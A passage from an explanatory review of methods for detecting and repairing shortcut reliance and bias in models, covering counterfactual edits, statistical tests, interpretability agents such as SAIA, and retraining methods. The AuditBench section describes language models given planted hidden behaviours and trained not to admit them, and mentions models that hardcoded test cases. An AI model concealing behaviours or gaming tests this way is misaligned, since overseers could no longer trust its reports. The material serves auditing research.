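Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. The published 95% confidence interval for the religion effect runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points, but it was calculated with a method for two independent groups of applications. With the illustrative counts, an interval that accounts for the pairing would run from about 2.2 to 5.2 points. The use of the unpaired method probably explains why a third of the 49 effects that Arcuschin and colleagues report have intervals that include zero, although all 49 passed McNemar's test.

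### Correcting for many hypotheses and repeated tests

If a program tests 50 unrelated factors at the 5% level and none has any effect, it has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. Arcuschin and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of hypotheses. With 50 hypotheses, each needs a p-value below 0.05/50 = 0.001. The McNemar statistic must therefore exceed about 10.8, which the illustrative value of 24.4 easily does.

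Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm, while the Benjamini–Hochberg correction in UNMASK limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. Bonferroni is therefore stricter and misses more small effects. With 1,000 to 2,000 pairs, the hiring, loan and admissions tests could reliably detect effects of about 4 to 5 points. They sometimes detected smaller ones, down to 1.5 points, but probably missed many others.

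Checking the results at every stage creates further chances for a false alarm. The program therefore uses a much stricter threshold early on, following a rule from clinical trials called O'Brien–Fleming spending:

α<sub>s</sub> = 2 × [1 − Φ(*z*/√*t*)]

Here *t* is the share of the available inputs used so far, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *z* is the value that corresponds to the final threshold (3.29 for a threshold of 0.001). The p-value must be below about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ after a quarter of the inputs, about 3 × 10⁻⁶ after half, and 0.001 at the end, so only a very strong effect can stop the test early.

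The program also drops a factor if, after at least 25 flips, its simulated chance of becoming significant is below 1%. Together, the stopping rules reduce the amount of testing by about a third compared with testing every factor in full.

### What the decision tests found

In the hiring task, five of the six models favoured women, and four favoured applicants whose names or affiliations suggested they were Black. QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers by 4.0 points. In the loan task, both Gemma 3 models favoured formal writing, and three models favoured fluent English. The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 points. The total of 49 includes several versions of the same idea, such as changing pronouns, changing first names and writing "male" before a job title.

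To check that the program can find a known factor, the researchers planted 40 biases in Gemma 3 27B by instructing it to favour certain loan applicants and hide the preference. The program found 34 of the biases and identified the direction of each correctly. It missed the other six because its check of the written reasoning wrongly marked the factor as cited. When the researchers instructed the model to state its preference openly, the program filtered out all 40 cases, as intended. The planted preferences were very strong ("Always APPROVE when…"), so the experiment gives little evidence about whether the program can detect effects of 2 or 3 points.

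Five runs of the loan test on Gemma 3 12B gave similar but not identical results. All five showed a gender effect, four showed effects of fluent English and formal tone, and two showed an effect of ethnicity. No effect changed direction between runs.

The edits test whether a feature changes the model's decisions, while the check on the reasoning tests whether the model mentions that feature. In the hiring task, living near the job raised a candidate's chance of an interview by 20 points, but the program left this factor out because the model's reasoning mentioned it every time a decision flipped. A tester looking for shortcuts should keep such results, since a feature the model mentions can still be irrelevant to the task.

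### Edits that change something else

An edit shows reliance on a feature only if nothing else that matters has changed. GPT-5.2's check removed 235 of 556 proposed factors (42%), mostly from the hiring task. One was résumé length, because GPT-4.1-mini shortened résumés by removing achievements and job details, so a preference for the longer version could have been a sensible preference for more experience. An edit meant to test the prestige of a school replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college, which also changed the level of the degree.

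The check isn't perfect. A human annotator rated 75 pairs on the same five-point scale as GPT-5.2, and 80% of the ratings were within one point of the model's. The religion example passed, although its two added sentences differ in more than religion. The Christian applicant is "attending my local church regularly", while the Hindu applicant is "actively involved in my community's temple activities". Active involvement in a community might make a borrower look more reliable. McNemar's test doesn't correct for a difference like this if it favours the same side in most pairs. Swapping the two religions while keeping the rest of each sentence would be a simple way to test for it.

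UNMASK's edits have similar limits. A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label and 98 had removed the pattern. Some errors were subtle, such as softening "never" to "rarely".

### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

Models can also change their answers when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence without changing the gender, it changed its answer in 14.1%. Without this second test, gender would have seemed to have a considerable influence.

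They recommend comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text, because paraphrases that change more of the text can also change more answers. In one medical task, paraphrases changed 6% of the answers when they altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% when they altered 60%. For each input, the tester measures how far the output probabilities move after the edit and after the paraphrase, then tests whether the edit moves them further on average.

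Yang and colleagues applied this to an earlier study of medical decisions by two Llama models. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, all for adding expressive language rather than changing or removing gender. Comparing the edits only with the model's own randomness would not have been enough. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had effects larger than that randomness, but only 2 of the 14 were still significant when compared with paraphrases.

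The comparison can still detect a real effect. On biographies of professors and nurses, changing the person's gender to female lowered Qwen3-32B's log-odds for "professor" by about 0.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 38%. For most biographies the probability was far from 50%, so the gender swap changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did.

A non-significant result doesn't prove that a feature has no effect. The medical dataset had only 100 patient descriptions, and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning, which would make the comparison too strict. A test that measures only the size of the changes can also miss a real preference. Such a preference tends to push probabilities in the same direction, while a paraphrase may raise some and lower others. McNemar's test uses the direction of the changes, which protects it from much of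 the noise that affects a simple count of flips.

UNMASK doesn't compare its edits with paraphrases, so the effects it reports may be too large. The sentence pairs it edits come from the training data and already have the label that the pattern predicts. A model usually gives that label a high probability on such examples, so almost any rewording is more likely to lower the probability than raise it. This can't explain all of the effects, since the same edits hardly affected RoBERTa for some patterns. But BERT may be more sensitive to rewording in general, and some of its drops were only about 7 points.

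### Features that disappear together

When several patterns occur in the same text, UNMASK normally removes them all in one edit. Suppose that removing one pattern alone would lower the probability by 2 points and removing another alone would lower it by 10. Removing both might lower it by 12, and the program would attribute all 12 points to each pattern. The first pattern would then pass the 3-point limit even though its own effect is only 2 points.

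On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava also removed each pattern on its own. Nine of the ten patterns still passed the significance test for BERT. Interjections did not (p = 0.068), although removing them together with other patterns had lowered the probability by about 24 points.

Removing features one at a time can miss a feature the model uses. If a model answers "contradiction" whenever it sees either "never" or "nothing", its answer will stay the same when the tester removes only one of them from a sentence that contains both. A tester with two overlapping candidates should therefore remove each alone and then both together.

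### Unusual wording in templates

Templates let a tester replace a single word and keep the rest of the sentence, but Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) found in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* that templates can still distort the result. Across many language models and several sets of templates, the models seemed to classify text about White people as negative unusually often.

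One template in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the study, describes a cartoonist of a given race as a person who specialises in drawing cartoons, which is neutral whatever the race. The researchers measured how often each model classified such neutral or positive sentences as negative for each race, then subtracted the average over six racial groups. On one of the three sets of templates, most of the models trained to judge sentiment classified sentences about White people as negative significantly more often than that average.

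Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect that the cause is markedness, the habit of mentioning a characteristic only when it departs from what the writer considers normal. American texts often refer to a "Black president" but call a White one simply "president". The phrase "White president" is therefore unusual, and a model may react to that instead of the race. The study doesn't isolate markedness from other explanations.

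The same problem could affect edits written by a language model. Two versions of one loan application used to test Claude Sonnet 4 differed only in whether the applicant was a "Caucasian janitor" or an "African American janitor". Stating ethnicity in this way raised approvals for minority applicants by 6.0 points, tied for the largest effect in the study. Markedness might explain part of this increase, but it is less likely to explain the hiring results, where many of the edits changed only a name, without mentioning race. A tester can compare explicit labels with names, and also include a version that doesn't indicate the group.

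### Cues that a rule can't express

UNMASK can test only for features that GPT-4o can write as rules, so it can't test for cues such as topic and style. In one part of a dataset for testing reward models (models that score other models' replies), none of 95 candidate rules separated the preferred replies from the rejected ones. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that there may have been no surface cue, or the rules may have been unable to express it.

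A rule may miss even a simple cue. In one contradictory pair, the second sentence claimed that no temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o's edit said that the temples "cannot" use the form because the style "is unknown". The negation rule returned false for the edit only because its word list includes "can't" but not "cannot". A model that responds to negation in general might treat the two versions alike, so a test using this edit could underestimate how much the model relies on negation.

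The program of Arcuschin and colleagues describes factors in ordinary language, so it can test loosely defined factors such as a formal tone, but no rule can confirm what the edit changed. In one published pair about a holiday loan, the formal version mentions the applicant's family, while the quoted part of the casual version mentions only the applicant. Gemma 3 27B approved the formal version and rejected the casual one. To tell whether the model responded to the tone or to the mention of family, a tester would need a formal version without the family and a casual version with it.

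## Agents that form and test hypotheses about a model

In this section, an agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It writes code, a program executes the code and adds the results to the language model's input, and the loop continues until the language model gives a final answer. An agent chooses each experiment after seeing the results of the last one, so like a person, it can design another test to settle an ambiguous result. The programs of Ravuru and Srivastava and of Arcuschin and colleagues don't do this, because they follow a fixed series of steps.

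*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, an early agent for studying image models. In one experiment, a network had learned to recognise four dog breeds from pictures in which each breed had its own type of background, and the test pictures changed the pairings. The researchers picked the 50 most informative of the 512 neurons in the final layer. MAIA experimented on each one and kept 22 that seemed to respond to the breed regardless of the background. A new classifier that used only those 22 neurons, fitted to the same training pictures, raised accuracy from 73.1% to 83.7%. When a standard statistical method chose 22 neurons instead, accuracy was only 75.7%, so the gain didn't come just from using fewer neurons. MAIA still needed a person to steer it, because it was prone to confirmation bias and drew conclusions from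 small samples.

### How SAIA investigates a detector

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built on MAIA in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. Their agent, SAIA, must test its conclusion by predicting the model's scores on new images. If the prediction fails, SAIA starts another round of experiments.

SAIA can test any model that takes an image and returns a score for some object. Its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, can call functions that score an image, retrieve the highest-scoring ImageNet images, generate images from a description, edit an image, or describe what several images have in common.

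In one case, Li and colleagues gave SAIA a suit detector that they had built to favour suits worn by men. The investigation went as follows:

1. SAIA looked at the pictures with the highest scores and listed possible explanations.
2. It tested black suits, which scored 0.75, 0.63 and 0.22. A test of corporate settings gave 0.83, 0.39 and 0.76, and SAIA concluded that the detector relied on corporate settings.
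3. A separate copy of the language model received this conclusion. It wrote descriptions of ten suit pictures that should score high and ten that should score low, and an image generator produced them.
4. The prediction failed. Some pictures with corporate settings scored low, and some without them scored high.
5. SAIA studied these pictures, tested the viewing angle and the wearer's gender, and concluded that the detector relied on a male wearer.
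6. In the second prediction test, the example pictures of men scored 0.65 to 0.75 and the others 0.17 to 0.27, so SAIA stopped.

SAIA decides whether to stop by comparing the average scores of the two sets of pictures. If the gap is below a threshold that the researchers chose by experiment, SAIA begins a new round. The instructions for the new round attribute the failed conclusion to "a fellow scientist", which may make the language model more likely to abandon it. Most runs end after two to four rounds. If a run reaches ten rounds, SAIA returns the conclusion that predicted the scores best. Each round takes 10 to 20 minutes, and a full ten-round run costs about $3.

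A failed prediction can also narrow a conclusion. SAIA first reported that a teddy bear detector relied on educational settings. In the prediction test, pictures of classrooms without people scored only moderately, while pictures of a child interacting with the bear scored highest.

### Detectors with a planted reliance

To measure how often SAIA is right, Li and colleagues assembled 130 detectors with a planted reliance of 18 kinds. These cover five colours, two materials, six settings, the object's state (such as an open umbrella), and the gender or age of the person with the object. Each detector combines two existing models. One gives the score *O* for the object, and the other checks for the planted attribute. A number α between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the reliance. For a bird detector that relies on beaches, the final score works like this:

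| Picture | Score | If *O* = 0.8 and α = 0.9 | If *O* = 0.8 and α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird on a beach | *O* | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Bird elsewhere | (1 − α) × *O* | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| No bird | Random, 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |

With α = 0.9, the detector responds to a bird in a forest much as it does to a picture with no bird. Few real shortcuts are that strong, and a trained network usually has several weaker ones. The benchmark is therefore easier than most real searches, but the right answer is known for every detector.

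The main measure is the predictiveness score. For each description of a detector, a program generates ten pictures that should score high and ten that should score low, then counts how many score as expected. If nine of the first ten score high and eight of the second ten score low, the predictiveness score is 17/20, or 0.85. A description unrelated to the detector's behaviour should get about 0.5.

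Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three alternatives. The first describes the detector in one step from its highest-scoring pictures, without experiments. The second is an agent in the style of MAIA, with the same tools and language model as SAIA but no prediction test. The third runs ten such agents independently and keeps the description with the highest predictiveness score. SAIA's predictiveness score rose over the rounds and ended higher than all three alternatives' scores, at both α = 0.9 and α = 0.5. It also approached the score of the true descriptions, which is a practical upper limit because the image generator and the detectors make mistakes.

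This measure favours SAIA because it closely resembles the test SAIA must pass before stopping. But the group of ten agents has a similar advantage, since its final description is also the one that predicts best. SAIA's lead over that group suggests that learning from a failed prediction helps more than making ten separate attempts.

A second measure avoids this problem. GPT-4 compared SAIA's description of a detector and an alternative's with the true description, and chose the one closer in meaning. With α = 0.9, it chose SAIA's 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the alternative, compared with 50% if it had no preference. This lead is modest, but GPT-4 had to choose even when both descriptions were equally good. If 60% of the detectors produced such ties, and these split evenly, SAIA would need to win three quarters of the remaining comparisons to reach 60% overall.

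SAIA beat the MAIA-style agent by about as much as it beat the one-step description, so experiments may add little unless something forces the agent to check its conclusion. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for an agent that explained what individual components of language models do. The agent called its tools an average of 14.2 times per component, but its explanations matched those of human experts about as well as explanations that the same language model wrote in one step from a fixed set of results.

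### When a detector relies on two attributes

Li and colleagues also built ten detectors that rely on two attributes. Five give a high score only when both attributes are present, and the other five do so when either is present. SAIA identified both attributes for four of the five detectors in the first group, but for only one of the five in the second. The MAIA-style agent did not identify both attributes for any of the ten.

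A bench detector that relies on wooden benches and beach settings shows why the second group is harder. With a full score of 0.8 and α = 0.9, its scores would be:

| Bench | Both attributes needed | Either attribute enough |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden, on a beach | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Wooden, in a city | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Metal, on a beach | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Metal, in a city | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Suppose SAIA concludes that the detector relies on wood. If the detector needs both wood and a beach, the prediction test will probably include wooden benches away from the beach. These score low although SAIA predicted high scores, so it has to continue. If either attribute is enough, every wooden bench scores high and metal benches away from the beach score low. Unless the test happens to include a metal bench on a beach, the prediction succeeds and SAIA stops without discovering that the detector also relies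 on beaches.

Li and colleagues suggest that stopping early probably caused the poor result. That would explain finding one attribute and missing the other, but SAIA did so for only one of the five detectors in this group. It found neither attribute for three of them. A better explanation for those three is that each attribute hides the effect of the other, as two negation words in one sentence can. For example, changing only the material or only the setting of a wooden bench on a beach leaves its score at 0.80. For the bench detector, SAIA settled on traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings, perhaps because such benches are often wooden. The percentages are rough because each group has only five detectors.

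### What SAIA found in CLIP and YOLOv8

SAIA also examined two widely used models, CLIP and a version of the object detector YOLOv8 for autonomous driving. The CLIP score is the similarity between the embeddings of a picture and a phrase such as "A picture of a scientist". Li and colleagues checked the findings by comparing the average scores of real photographs with and without each attribute.

| Model and object | Attribute | Generated pictures, with / without | Real photographs, with / without |
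|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Conventional classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, biker | Seen at 45 degrees or from behind | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Walking side-on at a city crossing | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All the differences go in the expected direction, but CLIP's are small on real photographs. For the wine glass, a third CLIP object, the difference shrank from 0.06 on generated pictures to 0.01 on real ones. An average alone doesn't show whether a difference that small is more than noise.

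The gaps for YOLOv8 are much larger, and the pedestrian result would matter if the model were used in a car, since people also cross the road away from crossings. But the researchers selected different photographs for each group instead of editing the same ones. Pedestrians away from a crossing may be smaller in the picture or partly hidden, which could lower the score. Placing the same pedestrian on a road with and without a crossing would be a better test.

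When SAIA finds that a model relies on a feature, that feature isn't necessarily a shortcut. For example, usually only the surroundings in a photograph show that someone is a teacher, so a classroom is reasonable evidence. Li and colleagues leave it to the model's users to decide which features are shortcuts.

### Turning automated checks into a bug report

Agents can also interpret checks that other software has already run. *DeepFix* (Seydou and Sharma, 2026) describes a tool that first runs an existing testing library, Deepchecks, on the data and the trained model. The library provides up to 80 checks: 44 for tables, 19 for text and 17 for images. They look for problems such as conflicting labels, examples that appear in both the training and test sets, and segments of the data where the model does badly.

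Three language-model agents then work in parallel. One reads the dataset's statistics, one reads the results of the checks, and one reads the saved model's details. A fourth agent combines their findings, proposes causes, searches the web for recommended practice, and ranks the problems by severity and confidence. The final report suggests a fix for each problem.

So far, Seydou and Sharma have validated DeepFix through interviews, live demonstrations and one consulting project, in which a model estimated food waste from photographs. DeepFix reported that 75% of the labels in the test set never occurred in training, and that brightness and colour differed greatly between the two sets. It recommended splitting the data again and standardising how people took the photographs. The advice was useful, but the underlying checks had already flagged these differences, so the case doesn't show how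 much the agents added. Seydou and Sharma plan a study with 30 participants and a comparison with simple fixed rules.

DeepFix's larger limitation for shortcuts is that it proposes causes without running new experiments on the model, so someone still has to confirm those causes with edits.

### Agents that audit language models

Other agents question a language model to find out how it behaves. *AuditBench* (2026) measured how often such an agent succeeds. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, using every combination of two planting methods and two methods of training the copy not to admit to the behaviour. Most of the behaviours aren't shortcuts, but one is close. A model with this behaviour gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally, so its judgement depends on an irrelevant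 fact about the user.

The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens and then makes ten guesses. A run succeeds if another language model judges that at least one guess describes the planted behaviour. The agent completed 16 runs on each model with each set of tools.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
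| Many varied prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model's reply must begin with | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |

A helper model wrote the prompts for the three best tools. When the agent had to write them itself, its success rate was about the same as with chat alone. The agent often did not use the tools, and it never used text continuation in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

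The agent rarely identified the favouritism towards Anthropic staff through chat. When a tool made the model write the user's messages, the model wrote users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This prompted the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies, and it found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker training against admitting it.

These detection rates are good for an open-ended search, but they overstate the agent's usefulness to a developer, who would have to investigate all ten of the guesses it is allowed. The rates also depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against admitting it. It succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from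 example conversations and had the stronger training. The second group is more realistic in that models also learn shortcuts from examples. But ordinary training doesn't teach a model to hide its shortcuts, which should make them easier to find.

Some misses may also occur because the models don't clearly show their planted behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and found that only seven clearly showed their planted behaviour. It compared them with Qwen3-14B, which suggests they came from AuditBench's smaller companion set. Sheshadri and colleagues report that all 56 Llama models showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original model.

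Tools that read a model's internal activity helped less than the best prompting tools. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, although on one model they raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16 by revealing features related to AI regulation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also reports that current tools of this kind give agents no clear gains. This is partly because agents have difficulty using the evidence. In models that cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the test cases, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

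### Does an agent find only what it expects?

An agent can test only the explanations that its language model proposes, and those probably favour biases that people often write about. The agent's instructions can narrow the search further. SAIA's instructions list types of bias to consider, including settings and demographics, with examples such as a preference for white dogs or for surfboards on beaches. These overlap with the attributes planted in the benchmark, which include white objects, beaches, gender and age. SAIA might do worse on a cue that its instructions don't suggest, such as a hospital tag. Audits of language models can have the same problem. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), the auditing agents were told to look for a preference, but not what it was for.

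Language models also tend to test their current guess with examples that fit it. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Failing to Falsify* with a game from psychology. The player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, proposes other triples, and learns whether each one fits. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6 may guess "even numbers that go up by two" and try 8, 10, 12. That triple would also fit if the rule were "any increasing numbers", whereas trying 1, 2, 3 would distinguish the two rules. All 11 language models proposed more triples that fitted their guess than triples that didn't. Instructions to consider opposites or alternatives raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% among the six that reasoned at length before answering. In similar games in *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), a high share of tests that fitted the model's guess strongly predicted failure.

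Li and colleagues tested whether expectations affect SAIA's descriptions by using 30 detectors that reverse a familiar association, such as an apron detector that favours men. SAIA's descriptions of these detectors had lower predictiveness scores than its descriptions of detectors with the familiar association. The researchers think the language model's existing beliefs probably limited its hypotheses and led to confirmation bias.

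The image generator could also explain some of the difference. It almost always draws a man when the prompt is "a person wearing a tie", so SAIA would seldom see a high score from a tie detector that favours women. Li and colleagues tested a related case, a tie detector that favours men, and controlled how often the generator drew men. SAIA found the detector's reliance on gender every time, but it needed more rounds when the generator mostly drew men. A tester can avoid some of this problem by always specifying the wearer's gender in the prompt.

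The reversed detectors are still valuable because a language model can't describe them correctly by repeating a stereotype. With an ordinary suit detector, an agent could guess that it favours men without running any experiments. Haklay and colleagues found that apparent discoveries can also come from memory, since the language model behind their agent seemed to have memorised the published answer to at least one of the tasks.

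The best reply to the objection is that SAIA has to predict which pictures will score low as well as which will score high, so it must run a kind of test that language models tend to neglect. In the suit example, this test ruled out corporate settings, which had been a natural first guess. SAIA's hypotheses about the reversed detectors also became more predictive over the rounds, so it corrected some of its errors even when the answer went against common associations.

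However, a prediction test can show that an explanation is wrong without suggesting the right one, and an incomplete explanation can pass, as with the wooden benches. A wrong explanation can also pass if the generator always draws two attributes together. For example, the first conclusion about the suit detector would have passed if every corporate picture had shown a man and every other picture a woman. Rott Shaham and colleagues therefore warn that an agent's failure to find a problem isn't evidence that the model has none. A tester can make the search depend less on the agent's ideas by giving the agent candidates from the data, such as slices with many errors or internal features that strongly affect the output.

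## Repairing a model that relies on a shortcut

Once a tester confirms that a model relies on a shortcut, developers can add training data, change how much each training example counts, or remove the shortcut from the model's representation. The representation is the list of numbers the model computes for each input before its final layer.

Repairing a model for a feature it doesn't use gains little and can lower its accuracy. Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on their film review classifier with eight word patterns that their edits had shown it did not rely on. Retraining the last layer hardly changed the classifier's accuracy (from 92.1% to 91.9%), but erasing the patterns from its representation lowered accuracy to 72.2%.

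### Training on failed tests

The simplest repair is to give the failed tests their correct labels and train the model further on them, together with the original data. Training then minimises

average loss on the original data + μ × average loss on the failed tests

where μ sets how much the failed tests count. The original data keep the model from forgetting what it already does well. When Ma and colleagues retrained a digit classifier on its misclassified 1s alone, for example, its accuracy on that digit fell.

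This repair can also create a new shortcut. The failed tests in a topic usually share one expected label. For example, "I am an immigrant myself" should be labeled "not negative". If every added sentence about immigrants has that label, the model can lower its loss by treating the word "immigrant" as a sign that a sentence isn't negative. Debiased-BERT had a reversed shortcut of this kind. Developers can reduce the risk by also adding sentences about immigrants that are negative.

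### Collecting similar examples

A handful of failures may be too few for a model to learn from. In *Data-Centric Debugging*, Singla, Chegini and colleagues used a model's failures to search for more training pictures. They chose 160 ImageNet classes that were difficult for 20 accurate models, and took 1,031 pictures from these classes that a standard network had misclassified. They set aside another 719 misclassified pictures for testing. They then searched Flickr for the class names and got about 950,000 pictures, many of which didn't show the named object.

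For each misclassified picture *x*, a program looked through the Flickr pictures *z* for the same class and selected up to 46 with the smallest distance

‖Φ(*x*) − Φ(*z*)‖²

where Φ is the embedding from a pretrained model. The best embeddings came from a model called DINO, which tended to find pictures with the same setting as well as the same object. This matters for shortcuts, because a search that starts from a frog in snow should return more frogs in snow. The researchers then trained new networks on ImageNet plus different selections of Flickr pictures.

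| Pictures added | Accuracy on the 719 set-aside mistakes | Accuracy on the 160 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 62.9% |
| All Flickr pictures | 23.1% | 49.2% |
| Random selection | 20.2% | 63.9% |
| Similar to known failures | 29.6% | 64.6% |

The original network scores 0% because the test contains only its mistakes. Any newly trained network would probably get some of them right, so the random selection is the fairer comparison. The similarity search improved on the random selection by about 9 points. Nobody had to identify the cause of the failures, but most of the mistakes remained.

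### Changing how much each example counts

Reweighting makes rare exceptions more important in training. Consider again the small bird network, whose score is *s* + 3*g* for shape *s* and background *g*, and compare it with a network whose score is just *s*. A common loss is log(1 + e<sup>−*m*</sup>), where *m* is the score in favour of the right answer. For *s* + 3*g*, *m* is 4 on a typical background and −2 on an exception, which gives losses of 0.02 and 2.13. For *s* alone, *m* is always 1 and the loss is 0.31. If 5% of pictures are exceptions, the two networks compare as follows:

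| What training minimises | Loss of *s* + 3*g* | Loss of *s* |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all pictures | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Average with exceptions counted 25 times | 1.22 | 0.31 |
| Average over equal numbers of typical pictures and exceptions | 1.07 | 0.31 |
| Loss on the worst group | 2.13 | 0.31 |

Between these two networks, ordinary training would prefer the one that relies on the background. Each of the other objectives reverses that preference.

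Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss on the worst group:

min<sub>θ</sub> max<sub>*g*</sub> (average loss of the model with parameters θ on group *g*)

The algorithm gives each group a weight. After each batch, it multiplies the weight by e<sup>η × loss</sup>, where η is a small step size and loss is the group's loss, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Groups with high losses therefore count more in the next step. The method needs a group label for every training example. It also helps little if a large network memorises the 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land, because the loss is then close to zero for every group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined it with stronger regularisation, which makes memorising harder.

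Just Train Twice (JTT) doesn't need group labels for the training data. Developers train a model for a few passes through the data, collect the examples it misclassifies, and train a second model with each of those examples counted, say, 25 times. This works if most of the misclassified examples are exceptions to the shortcut. It may fail if they are mostly mislabelled or difficult examples, or if there are too few of them. BERT misclassified only about 3% of the CivilComments training data, so Ravuru and Srivastava left JTT out of their comparison on that dataset.

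The results for JTT are uneven. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, found that JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 80.3% to 86.7% on Waterbirds but lowered it from 45.6% to 40.6% on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender. They also note that methods that infer the groups usually still need group labels in the validation data to choose their settings.

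A product of experts uses a second, deliberately limited model. This bias model sees only the shortcut features, such as whether a sentence contains a negation. During training, the program multiplies its probabilities by those of the main model and rescales them:

*p*(label) ∝ *p*<sub>main</sub>(label) × *p*<sub>bias</sub>(label)

Suppose there are two labels, the main model gives each a probability of 50%, and the bias model gives the correct label 90%. The combined probability of the correct label is also 90%, so the main model learns little from this example. If the bias model gives the correct label only 10%, the combined probability is 10%, and the main model receives a training signal nine times as strong to correct the error. Developers discard the bias model after training.

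### Retraining the last layer on balanced groups

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) refits only the last layer of a network, using data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. This can work because the earlier layers may already compute useful features, such as the shape of a bird's bill, that the last layer gives too little weight.

For one yes/no feature and two labels, there are four groups. In the Waterbirds training data, the smallest has 56 pictures, so a program draws 56 at random from each:

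| Background | Waterbirds | Landbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 1,057 → 56 | 184 → 56 |
| Land | 56 → 56 | 3,498 → 56 |

Before this step, the odds of a water background were 1,057/56, or 18.9, for waterbirds and 184/3,498, or 0.05, for landbirds. Afterwards they are 1 for both. The program then fits the last layer to these 224 pictures by logistic regression, minimising

average of log(1 + e<sup>−*y*(*w*·*z* + *b*)</sup>) + λ‖*w*‖²

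where *z* is the frozen representation of a picture, *y* is +1 or −1 for its label, and *w* and *b* are the new weights and constant. Fitting takes little computing power, but balancing discards 95% of the pictures.

It is better to draw the groups from data the model hasn't seen, because a network that has memorised the exceptions in its training data may represent them differently from new ones. Developers therefore usually use part of the validation set.

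Ravuru and Srivastava's program, UNMASK, creates the groups without human labeling. It has a Python rule for each confirmed shortcut and applies it to the training data. Each rule splits the examples under each label into those that match and those that don't, so a dataset with three labels, such as MultiNLI, has six groups per rule. The program balances the groups for each rule separately and then pools the examples. The pooled set may not be exactly balanced for every rule, because examples drawn to balance negation can still be unbalanced in word overlap.

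### Erasing a direction

If the representation encodes the shortcut along a known direction *v* of length 1, a program can subtract that part:

*x*′ = *x* − (*x*·*v*)*v*

In the earlier example with two neurons, water has the direction (1, 0). A picture of a beak gives the neurons the values (−1, 1.73), and a picture of water and a beak gives (1, 1.73). Erasing water turns both into (0, 1.73), so the later layers receive the same input whether or not water was present. But the beak's signal also shrinks, from a length of 2 to 1.73, because its direction overlaps with that of water. LEACE calculates such a projection in one step, without gradient descent.

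Zheng and colleagues' method, ShortcutProbe, looks for the directions itself and then retrains the last layer to stop using them. It starts from held-out inputs that the model puts in the same class, some correctly and some wrongly. Whatever these inputs share may be a shortcut, since it leads to the same answer for different true labels. The program learns a small set of directions such that the projection of an input onto them, *Pz*, is enough for the last layer *h* to give the model's answer *ŷ*. It minimises

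loss(*h*(*Pz*), *ŷ*) + η‖*Pz* − *z*‖²

The second term keeps the projection close to the original representation *z*. The program then refits the last layer by minimising

(loss on the full representations) ÷ (loss on the projections)

which favours right answers from the whole representation and wrong answers from the suspected shortcut alone.

On CelebA, ShortcutProbe raised worst-group accuracy from 45.6% to 83.4%, compared with 72.2% for DFR using class labels instead of group labels. On Waterbirds, the two methods were nearly equal, at 90.8% and 90.3%. One likely reason is that Sagawa and colleagues put half of each class on each background in the validation data, so any method that retrains on those data gets balanced backgrounds without using group labels. When Zheng and colleagues used the training data instead, ShortcutProbe barely helped on Waterbirds because the model made no mistakes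 on those data for the method to learn from.

It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from finding the right directions. Zheng and colleagues report that the method still helped on chest X-rays when they used random directions.

### The same repairs on two tasks

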